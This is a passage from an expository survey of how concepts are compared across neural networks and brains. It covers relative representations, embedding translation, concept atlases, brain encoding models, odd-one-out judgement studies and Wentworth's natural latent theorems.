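Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, need far fewer pairs and don't train a map. They choose a set of anchors, items that both networks have processed, and describe every other item by its similarity to them:

r(x) = ( cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ) ),

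where a₁ to aₘ are the anchors' activations and cos is the cosine of the angle between two activations. For example, suppose the anchors are a cat and a car, and network B's space is a rotated copy of A's at twice the scale.

| Item | Network A | Network B | Network B, with 10 added to the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (anchor) | (5, 0) | (6, 8) | (6, 18) |
| car (anchor) | (−3, 4) | (−10, 0) | (−10, 10) |
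| dog | (4, 3) | (0, 10) | (0, 20) |
| dog's relative representation | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.95, 0.71) |

The dog's activations in A and B look unrelated, but its relative representation is the same in both, because rotating or rescaling a space doesn't change its angles. The method fails in the last column because adding a constant to one unit moves the whole space away from the origin, which changes the angles. The networks' activations therefore need to be centred. The method also fails if one network stretches some directions more than others, or if the anchors are too few or too similar to distinguish the remaining items.

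Moschella and colleagues tested the method on Word2Vec and FastText, two older systems that represent words as points. They used 300 random words as anchors for a shared vocabulary of about 20,000. In the original coordinates, the two systems had essentially no neighbours in common. In relative coordinates, a word's closest match in the other system was usually the word itself, and roughly five of its ten nearest neighbours were the same. Later layers trained on relative coordinates can also take input from a different network without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that this works between networks with different starting weights or architectures, and between languages when translated texts serve as anchors.

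### Translating without any pairs

Sometimes there are no anchors, as when two collections of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent passages) were made by different models from different texts. In 2025, Jha and colleagues proposed vec2vec, which translates embeddings between models without paired examples. According to Puri and colleagues, vec2vec trains its maps with a cycle-consistency loss, which is low when an embedding translated to the other model's space and back ends up close to where it started. They say this training takes a lot of compute.

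Requiring a representation to survive translation into another network and back doesn't determine the translation uniquely. Dhimoila and colleagues show that, for linear maps, the outward translation can include any invertible transformation R as long as the return translation includes R⁻¹, which cancels it. When they trained sparse autoencoders for image models only on reconstruction and round trips, the translation score was 0.07 and the concept score was 0. They didn't test vec2vec, and text embeddings may be an easier case.

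A method without pairs must therefore rely on the shapes of the two collections. If 70% of the pictures in the earlier example show dogs, the map x → −x puts 70% of the points at −1, where B has only 30%, so comparing the distributions reveals the mistake. But if A's collection is 70% dogs and B's is 70% cats, the wrong map fits perfectly. Translation without pairs is thus riskiest when the collections cover different subjects or when their shapes are too symmetrical to reveal the correct orientation.

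### Reusing one set of labels

Atlas-Alignment puts the idea of labelling once into practice. Puri and colleagues used an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 automatically labelled features, as a "Concept Atlas". They ran 500,000 short texts through Gemma and a new model, and recorded each atlas feature's and each unit's strongest response to each text. This avoids having to line up tokens, which different models divide differently. If A_c contains the atlas features' responses and A_s the new model's, they look for the table T that minimises

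‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖², subject to TTᵀ = I.

The orthogonal Procrustes condition prevents the map, T, from stretching the space. Each row of T describes one unit of the new model in terms of atlas features. To search for "chess", a researcher selects the chess features in the atlas and uses T to score how closely each of the new model's units matches them. Adding these scores to the model's activations steers it towards chess.

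Puri and colleagues tested whether the atlas could find a unit of Llama 3.1 8B from texts they wrote about the concept it responds to. The correct unit nearly always came first, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The test was made easier by keeping only 454 units, which already had good descriptions and responded strongly to the texts. The reported chance score of 0.015 matches a random ranking of 454 candidates, so the search probably didn't include the thousands of units that are harder to describe. The choice of map also mattered, as ordinary linear regression scored 0.85 with 10,000 texts but only 0.03 with all 500,000.

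For steering, they tried ten concepts, including gardening and video games, and a language model judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. If r₀ is the share that do so without steering and r the highest share at any steering strength, the score is

100 × (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

To measure what is lost in transfer, they compared directions translated from the atlas with directions computed in Llama itself.

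| Llama layer | Computed in Llama | Translated from the atlas | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

Translation lowered scores by an average of 5.6 points out of about 38. In a separate test, steering with atlas features at all five layers raised the score to 85. These scores measure only whether the text expresses the concept, so steering could score well even if it made the writing worse. The method also can't search for a concept that the atlas lacks. This limitation matters most when the new model is more capable than the one people labelled, since it may have useful concepts that the older model never formed.

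### Comparing curved regions

All these methods treat concepts as directions or compare whole spaces, but some concepts, such as the days of the week, form curved shapes. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, look for regions of any shape in which activations are densely packed. They take 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences, compress each layer's activations to 50 dimensions with a method that preserves neighbourhoods, and group the dense areas into concepts. Each token i receives a list of memberships Pᵢ, one for each concept. The similarity of two tokens is

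s_P(i, j) = 1 − ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|,

which is 1 if they have the same memberships and 0 if they belong fully to different concepts. For two models with memberships P and Q, the concept-based alignment score is 1 minus the average of |s_P(i, j) − s_Q(i, j)| over all pairs of tokens. If one model groups dog with wolf and car with van, and another groups only dog with wolf, they disagree about one pair out of six and score 0.83.

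Even unrelated models would score above zero, because the formula treats two unassigned tokens as identical and, in the median case, only 45% of tokens belonged to any concept. If each assigned token belongs fully to one of many concepts, two models that assign tokens independently would score about 0.63.

Specht and colleagues compared how models group individual tokens. Concepts matched strongly between Qwen3 models of different sizes at similar relative depths. They matched much less well between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, although some correspondence remained in the middle layers. Puri and colleagues successfully steered Llama using a Gemma atlas, but they transferred broad themes and summarised whole texts. The two results may be compatible, because two models could both have a usable direction for gardening and still group most tokens differently.

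Specht and colleagues also followed one model through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and is trained first to imitate example answers, then on examples of which answers are preferable, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. Scores between corresponding layers stayed above 0.8 throughout, which suggests that most concepts form before fine-tuning. Training on example answers changed the concepts most. Scores between the last two versions were about 0.85 in most layers, so the final stage largely preserved the concepts from the stage before.

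For most pairs of versions, alignment dropped between layers 14 and 15 and stayed lower until about layer 22. When the researchers matched individual concepts between the versions from before and after preference training, the pairs at layer 14 mostly made sense, but those at layer 15 included "name beginnings" with "equality symbols". Anyone who reuses a base model's labels after fine-tuning should therefore recheck these middle layers first, even when the overall score is high.

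## Do brains and artificial networks represent concepts alike?

The methods for comparing two networks also work for comparing a network with a brain. This comparison tests more directly whether machines have human concepts, because two networks can share categories that no person uses. It is also harder, because brain recordings are incomplete and noisy.

### Cells that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people whose epilepsy doesn't respond to drugs, and researchers can use the electrodes to record single cells while the patients are awake. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that respond to one person or object in many forms. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* reports that one of these "concept cells" fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for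 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name.

Concept cells resemble the "grandmother cell" that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin imagined in the 1960s, which would respond to one familiar person. But a concept cell doesn't always match one concept exactly. The Oprah Winfrey cell also responded weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston cell didn't respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, but did respond to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Researchers can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, so a cell may also respond to people they never tested. A label based on a cell's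 strongest responses can therefore mislead, just like a label for a sparse autoencoder feature.

Many selective cells respond to a picture without responding to the name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 cells that responded to exactly one picture, of which only 86 (27%) also responded to the matching written name. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* explains that a group of cells, not a single cell, represents each concept. A picture activates some cells in the group and a name activates others, and the cells activated first then activate the rest.

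Brain imaging detects coarse patterns across whole regions, such as the separation of animate from inanimate things, but not the activity of single cells. Most comparisons between language models and brains use fMRI, so they test whether a network matches these coarse patterns and reveal little about concept cells.

### Predicting a brain from a network

Most recent studies use an encoding model, which predicts the brain's responses from the network's activations, rather than RSA, which compares tables of distances. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used encoding models.

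A person reads a set of sentences in a scanner, and the network processes the same sentences. Let X be the network's activations, with one row for each sentence, and y the responses of one voxel. Ridge regression finds the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖².

The second term keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting when the network has more units than there are sentences. The researchers then use w to predict the voxel's responses to new sentences. They score the predictions by their correlation with the real responses or by

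R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the training average).

Suppose the voxel's average response during training was 3, and its responses to four new sentences are 2, 4, 1 and 5. Guessing 3 every time gives a total squared error of 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. If the network predicts 3, 3, 2 and 4, its total squared error is 4, so R² = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

Even a perfect model couldn't reach an R² of 1, because the voxel responds somewhat differently each time the person reads the same sentence. The noise ceiling is the highest score that this noise allows. If responses to the same sentences on two occasions correlate at 0.75, then about 75% of the variance is repeatable, and the ceiling for R² is 0.75. The network's R² of 0.6 therefore means it explains 0.6/0.75, or 80%, of the explainable variance. Dividing by the ceiling is fair, but it can make weak predictions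 look impressive. An R² of 0.03 with a ceiling of 0.04 comes to 75%, and a small error in estimating such a low ceiling would change that percentage greatly.

A high score means that a linear map can predict the brain's responses from information in the network. The two systems may still have different geometries, because the map can enlarge some of the network's directions and ignore others. The score also doesn't show which information the predictions relied on.

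### High scores without any language

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, explained 100% of the explainable variance in one set. They took this as evidence that the brain may be optimised to predict the next word, as GPT-2 is. Even untrained models predicted the recordings well, which led to speculation that the transformer design itself is brain-like.

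Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings. They focused on an fMRI dataset in which people read passages of three or four sentences and were scanned once after each sentence. The dataset contains two experiments, with nine and six participants. Earlier studies had divided the sentences at random into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. But fMRI signals change slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. A model that represents only which passage a sentence comes from can therefore help predict the test responses.

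To show how much this matters, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language. It gives similar lists of numbers to nearby sentences in a passage and perpendicular lists to sentences from different passages. With random splits, this model scored higher than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second.

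The random splits were also misleading about which layers are most brain-like. They favoured GPT2-XL's early and late layers, but when the researchers kept each passage entirely in the training or test set, the middle layers did best. The two sets of layer scores correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

The success of untrained models had an even simpler explanation in sentence position and length. GPT-2 adds a different vector to each word depending on its position in the text, so even with random weights its activations carry information about where a sentence comes in a passage. Longer sentences also give larger total activations, because one of GPT-2's nonlinear functions makes activations positive on average and the researchers add them up across the words in a sentence. With passages kept together, a regression on just sentence length and position predicted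 brain activity better than any combination that included untrained GPT2-XL. After correction for the number of tests, adding the untrained model didn't significantly improve the predictions for any voxel.

Training made a difference, but mostly through the meanings of individual words. Sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context, largely explained the trained model's score. Word senses and sentence structure explained a small additional amount. This supports a link between word meanings in text and in the brain, but researchers don't need a large language model to find it. The main results come from one dataset and one model, GPT2-XL, although Feghhi and colleagues repeated the analysis of trained models with RoBERTa-Large.

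Other studies have found similarities that remain under different controls. López-Cardona and colleagues report that Merlin and Toneva controlled for word-level information and for how well a model predicts the next word, and found that some of the model's match with the brain's language regions remained.

The evidence that larger models are more brain-like is weaker. Antonello and colleagues found that predictions of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size, but larger models also have more activations, which give a regression more predictors. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona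 and colleagues conclude that the literature supports the Platonic hypothesis, but this seems too strong for the claim about size, since controlling for the number of activations can remove the trend.

It is also unclear what a successful match for language would look like. For vision, researchers already knew the rough order of the brain's processing stages, so they could check whether a network's layers matched those stages in the same order. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that researchers have no comparable reference for language, so they can't easily tell whether a match reflects a shared mechanism or only a correlation.

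### Regions that respond to a concept in any format

A brain region that represents the concept "bird" should respond similarly whether a person reads a sentence about birds or sees a picture of one. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for such regions in fMRI recordings of 17 people. Each person saw 180 concepts, from "table" to "emotion", as a sentence, a labelled picture and a word cloud that surrounded the concept's name with related words.

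For each voxel, the researchers listed its average response to every concept in each format. If S, P and W are the lists for sentences, pictures and word clouds, the voxel's semantic consistency is the average correlation between them:

C = ⅓ [ r(S, P) + r(S, W) + r(W, P) ].

A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats scores high, while one that responds to every picture but to no text scores low unless it still ranks the concepts similarly across formats. Highly consistent voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere: one in the temporal lobe, one in the frontal lobe, and one involved in vision on the underside of the brain.

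Ryskina and colleagues then predicted the brain's responses from 15 models, some trained only on text and others on text and images. Across 360 brain areas, the models made better predictions for areas with more consistent voxels. This correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures, because the models also predicted activity in areas that respond to images without representing concepts consistently.

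To check whether these results simply mean that the models match areas that process language, the researchers also measured how much more strongly each voxel responded to real sentences than to strings of invented words. In the visual region, prediction accuracy rose with semantic consistency (a correlation of 0.33) but not with the preference for language (0.01). RSA also showed that every model matched all three regions well above a shuffled baseline, but larger models in a family had no clear advantage.

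The leak that Feghhi and colleagues found is unlikely to explain this. The concepts appeared in random order, so neighbouring scans weren't related in meaning. The three formats also had separate scanning sessions, so a slow drift in the signal couldn't make a voxel consistent across them. However, the concept's name appeared in every format, including next to the picture, so a voxel that responded to the printed word "bird" could pass the test. This is a real possibility because the visual region lies next to an area that responds to written words. Pictures without labels would give a cleaner test.

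### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can also avoid the problems of brain scans by comparing the choices that people and networks make. The largest such project uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants see three objects and choose the one least like the others. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine.

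There are about a billion possible triplets, and the dataset has 4.7 million judgements from more than 12,000 people. Researchers fill the gaps with a model that gives each object a short list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that people pair objects i and j and reject k is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ) ].

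Suppose there are just two dimensions, "food" and "drink". A tomato is (1, 0), milk and wine are both (1, 1), and a table is (0, 0). The model predicts that people pair the tomato with the milk 58% of the time when the third object is the table, but only 21% of the time when it is the wine.

People can usually name the dimensions that this method finds in human judgements. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66, including "animal-related", "valuable or precious", "tubular" and "red".

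Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to language models and collected 4.7 million judgements. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. The judgements again produced 66 interpretable dimensions, and grouped objects much as people do. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reported that models trained on both images and text matched human choices better.

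Du and colleagues also found that the models' dimensions aligned strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. This connects the models' judgements to the brain, but it may not be a demanding test. Regions with such broad preferences could match any system that separates people and animals from buildings, even if its finer distinctions were unlike ours.

Language may also convey some parts of a concept better than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people and language models on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They found that models trained without sensory experience failed to recover the features that depend on the senses and movement.

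### Similar choices for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether similar scores reflect similar dimensions in the vision network VGG-16, which was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each triplet of images, they treated the two whose activations in one of the network's last layers had the largest dot product as the pair, and the third as the odd one out. They fitted the same kind of model to 20 million of these choices and to the human judgements, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The human dimensions accounted for 91% of the explainable variance in similarity.

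RSA gave a moderate correlation of 0.55 between the network and people. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but most matched less well. Two experts then classified the dimensions without knowing which came from the network. Most human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether an object is food. The network, like four others, relied much more on appearance or a mixture of appearance and meaning. CLIP, which also learns from text, had a smaller visual bias.

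Standard interpretability methods made the network's dimensions look more human than they were. Heat maps highlighted sensible parts of each picture, and artificial images designed to activate a dimension strongly fitted the label people gave it. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with the matching human ones, they found that the network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some cages and wire mesh. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. A network that matches people's choices on ordinary pictures may therefore choose differently when appearance and meaning conflict, as in a picture of an empty cage.

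### What makes a language model's judgements more human-like?

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS concepts. They asked each model 35,000 questions, such as which of two items is more like a third, and used the answers to place the concepts in a 30-dimensional space. They rotated, rescaled and shifted this space to fit the human one as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variance in the human space it explained.

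Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good fit. Larger models also fitted better when size was considered on its own (a correlation of 0.45). After the researchers adjusted for the other factors, the total number of parameters no longer predicted fit, but wider layers still predicted a better one. Training on images did not predict fit on its own and predicted a slightly worse fit after the adjustment. This conflicts with the report on Du and colleagues' models, but Studdiford and colleagues tested few models trained on images and asked about the objects in words. The main results were similar for 213 emotion words.

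More capable models weren't always more human-like. GPT-5.4 matched people less closely than some open models that scored much lower on reasoning tests. FastText, a far smaller system with static word embeddings, matched people surprisingly well.

The study doesn't show that instruction tuning changes a model's concepts. A model without this training may understand the objects but answer the questions erratically, which would make its concepts look less human. As this explanation would predict, models that matched people better also tended to score higher on a test of following instructions (a correlation of 0.68). Studdiford and colleagues compared answers because they knew of no general way to find where a model stores its knowledge of meaning. They also stress that their evidence is correlational, and that establishing the causes would require training models with only one factor changed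 at a time.

### Matching brains without shared pictures

If people's brains differed greatly, there would be no common human pattern for a network to match. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tested how similar brains are by trying to translate between them without any shared examples. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. Nearly all the photographs were shown to only one person.

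For each person, the researchers trained a small network to turn brain responses into points, so that responses to repeated views of the same photograph landed close together. They then grouped each person's points into clusters and matched clusters between people by comparing how each cluster related to that person's other clusters. The matched clusters gave a first guess at a rotation from one person's space to another's, which the researchers refined by repeatedly pairing nearby points. Because the result depended on the random starting point, they made ten attempts for each pair of people. They kept the combination in which translating from one person to a third through a second agreed best with translating directly from the first to the third.

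The researchers tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that were not used in training. They translated one person's response to a photograph, then ranked the other person's responses by how close they were to the translation. The last two rows of the table give the best result from four artificial networks, which the researchers mapped to the brain using paired examples.

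| Method | Average rank of the correct photograph | Correct photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 258 | 0.2% |
| Rotation between two people, no shared photographs | 2.7 | 78% |
| One common space for all eight people | 2.1 | 82% |
| Best map trained on shared photographs | 1.6 | 89% |
| Network to brain, distances preserved | 13.3 | 29% |
| Network to brain, ridge regression | 5.9 | 51% |

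The rotations did almost as well as maps trained on shared photographs. The conditions favoured translation without pairs, because everyone saw photographs from the same large collection, which gave the clouds of points similar shapes. The method couldn't have succeeded by memorising timing or order, since it had no matching examples to learn from.

Another person's brain was a better guide than any of the four networks, even though the networks had the advantage of paired examples. Ridge regression did much better than the map that preserved distances, so the networks contained much of the relevant information but arranged it differently. The comparison with networks somewhat favours the brains, because the researchers trained all the brain spaces in the same way to keep only what was stable across repeated views, but used the networks' final layers unchanged. They acknowledge that the common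 training method may account for some of the similarity between people.

The task also required identifying a particular photograph, not the kind of object in it. Choosing the wrong picture of a dog counted as an error, so layout and colour, as well as concepts, may have contributed to the success. The study is good evidence that visual responses have a similar structure across people, but it doesn't show how much of that structure is conceptual.

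### Networks trained on brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. It tracks changes much faster than fMRI but locates them less precisely. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained on EEG converge with one another and with networks trained on images and text. They used 14 EEG models from five families and recordings from six people who each watched three hours of the TV series *The Big Bang Theory*. They gave the video to vision models and written descriptions of the scenes to language models.

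Calibration by shuffling doesn't work well here, because recordings change gradually over time. If two unrelated signals both drift slowly, the nearest neighbours of each ten-second window may be the windows just before and after it, so the signals would have the same neighbours despite having nothing else in common. Shuffling would put the chance level at only 0.5%, for five neighbours among 1,080 windows. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one whole recording in time relative to the other, which preserves the drift but breaks the link between brain activity and what was on the screen.

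A regression tested how well general properties of the signal, such as the strength of different brain rhythms, could be recovered from each EEG model's activations. Within each family, models that did better on this test agreed more with models from other families, on both neighbour overlap and CKA. Size didn't consistently predict agreement. For one family, neighbour overlap with a vision model rose with size, but overlap measured after a time shift rose too, so the apparent convergence came from models becoming more sensitive to slow changes.

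Better EEG models were also more similar to language models on CKA, but not consistently on neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse pattern between vision and language models. The link between EEG model quality and similarity to vision models was weaker. Waehner and colleagues suggest that sights and sounds determine which EEG windows are close neighbours, while the overall geometry depends more on meaning, but they didn't test this.

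The result is tentative because it comes from only six viewers and one television series. It is also weak evidence about individual concepts, because brain rhythms mostly reflect a person's general state, such as how alert they are. A scene that makes viewers more alert may also have a distinctive description, so the two sets of representations could agree even if neither contains a concept such as "dog" or "promise".

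## When is translation between two sets of concepts guaranteed?

Similarity scores can show that particular networks or brains agree, but they don't guarantee that others will. A guarantee requires a theorem proving that if two minds meet certain conditions, one mind's concepts determine the other's. The main theorems of this kind grew out of John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

### What matters far away

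In 2021, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that a summary much shorter than a full description can capture what matters about a system from far away. The second is that minds of many different designs learn roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, machines might converge with one another on concepts that people don't have.

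Wentworth's first formal result concerns only the claim about the world. Suppose a system passes through a chain of states X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, where each state depends only on the one before. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₙ), the number of bits that Xₙ reveals about X₀, can never rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it levels off. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem shows that the information about X₀ that survives in the limit consists of quantities that stay the same from one step to the next, f(Xₙ) = f(Xₙ₊₁).

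For example, let X₀ be two random bits, and let each step copy one of them exactly and flip the other 10% of the time. X₁ carries 1.53 bits of information about X₀, and X₁₀ carries 1.008. Far down the chain, only the information in the exactly copied bit remains. Similarly, collisions soon scramble the positions of molecules in a sealed, insulated container, but the total energy stays the same. The theorem doesn't involve minds, so it can't show that anyone would form a concept of energy.

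### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same probabilities for two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two parts of a scene or the same place at two times. Alice explains the observations with her own latent variable, Λᴬ, and Bob with his, Λᴮ. As in Quine's argument, matching predictions don't guarantee that the latents match. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he has chosen.

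They require each latent to account for everything that links X₁ and X₂, a condition called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

If the observables are rolls of a die with an unknown bias, the bias is a mediator, because once someone knows the bias, earlier rolls don't help predict later ones.

The other condition is redundancy, which means that each observable is enough by itself to recover the latent:

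Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch shows the colour. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be measured from any reasonably large chunk of the gas. Once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

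### Why the guarantee holds

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Let Λ be a mediator and let Λ′ be the bicycle's colour, which someone can read from either observable. For a given value of Λ, let p be the probability that the colour is red. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the colours read from them are independent too. The chance of reading red from X₁ and another colour from X₂ is therefore p(1 − p). But the two readings always agree, so p(1 − p) = 0 and p is 0 or 1. The same holds for every other colour, so each value of Λ determines the colour.

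Real latents meet the conditions only approximately. The conditional entropy H(Λ′ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the dependence between the observables that Λ fails to explain. The uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is then at most

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine it. Alice doesn't need to know anything else about how Bob models the world.

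No other kind of latent gives Alice this certainty. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which is a legitimate mediator because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. To be certain of translation, Alice therefore needs a latent that is a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be redundant, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks, and nothing ensures that she can recover it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

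### Three examples

Suppose two cameras photograph the same object. Each picture contains a shared bit S, which records whether the object is a tree, and a private bit of noise, N₁ or N₂. All three bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table gives the errors, in bits, for several possible latents.

| Latent | Dependence it leaves unexplained | Uncertainty about it given X₁ | Uncertainty about it given X₂ |
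|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S and N₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S, N₁ and N₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

S is an exact natural latent, so Alice can rely on it. Bob might store N₁ and a bit that records whether N₁ equals S. Together, these two entries determine S, but neither is "tree", and neither alone gives any information about S.

Now remove the noise bits, and let X₂ be a copy of X₁ that is wrong 10% of the time. Every combination of values can occur, so the only functions of X₁ and X₂ that always agree are constants. A constant leaves 0.53 bits of dependence unexplained, so no exact natural latent exists. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent, it mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only X₂ is left with

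−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about it. If Bob uses X₂, even the best translation of his latent into hers will be wrong one time in ten.

The third example is from *Natural Latents*. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and differ mainly when the bias is close to one half. On average, the second 1,000 flips leave only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first.

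The bias mediates between the batches, so it must nearly determine Carol's result. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound includes the redundancy error twice and limits the remaining uncertainty to 0.12 bits. The sharper bound above lowers this to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own result exactly. Carol could still translate "mostly heads" into Bob's terms if he described the coin by its odds or by any other mediator. But "mostly heads" isn't itself a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. By a rough calculation, it leaves about 3 bits of dependence between the two counts of heads, since a coin that gave 900 heads in one batch will probably give about 900 in the next.

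The example works only because Carol groups her flips into large batches, since a single flip reveals little about the coin. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping in general because their error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. They would treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each.

### The conjecture about noisy latents

Redundancy as defined above is a strict condition. Suppose a room's temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the mirror from the person's skin. If someone knows only whether the mirror is foggy, they learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and still don't know the exact temperature.

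Such a latent is called a stochastic natural latent. It has to mediate, but redundancy requires only that I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) be small, so that once one observable is known, the other adds little information about the latent. A deterministic natural latent, the kind used in the guarantee above, is one that each observable nearly determines. An earlier version of the paper, Wentworth's *Natural Latents*, used the stochastic kind and showed only that Alice's latent was a stochastic function of Bob's, so Bob might know the probabilities of its values without knowing which value it had.

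Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one also exists. In the mirror example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror. A reader pointed out that this works only if fog and goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures.

When the errors are zero, the conjecture is easy to prove. The possible pairs of X₁ and X₂ fall into separate blocks, either observable alone determines the block, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. The hard part is showing that small errors stay small.

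The noisy copy shows how the two kinds can differ. A hidden bit Z could produce both X₁ and X₂, each with an error rate of 5.3%, so that they disagree 10% of the time. Z mediates perfectly, so its only error comes from the 0.17 bits of information about Z that each observable adds to the other, which gives a total stochastic error of 0.34 bits. No deterministic function of X₁ and X₂ has a total error below 0.47 bits, about 1.4 times as much. The conjecture is that this ratio never exceeds some fixed number C for any pair of observables.

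In April 2025, the pair's *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof. Four months later they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof first resamples the latent, replacing it with a random draw based on what one observable reveals about it. It then adjusts the new latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another, and merges values that lead to the same predictions.

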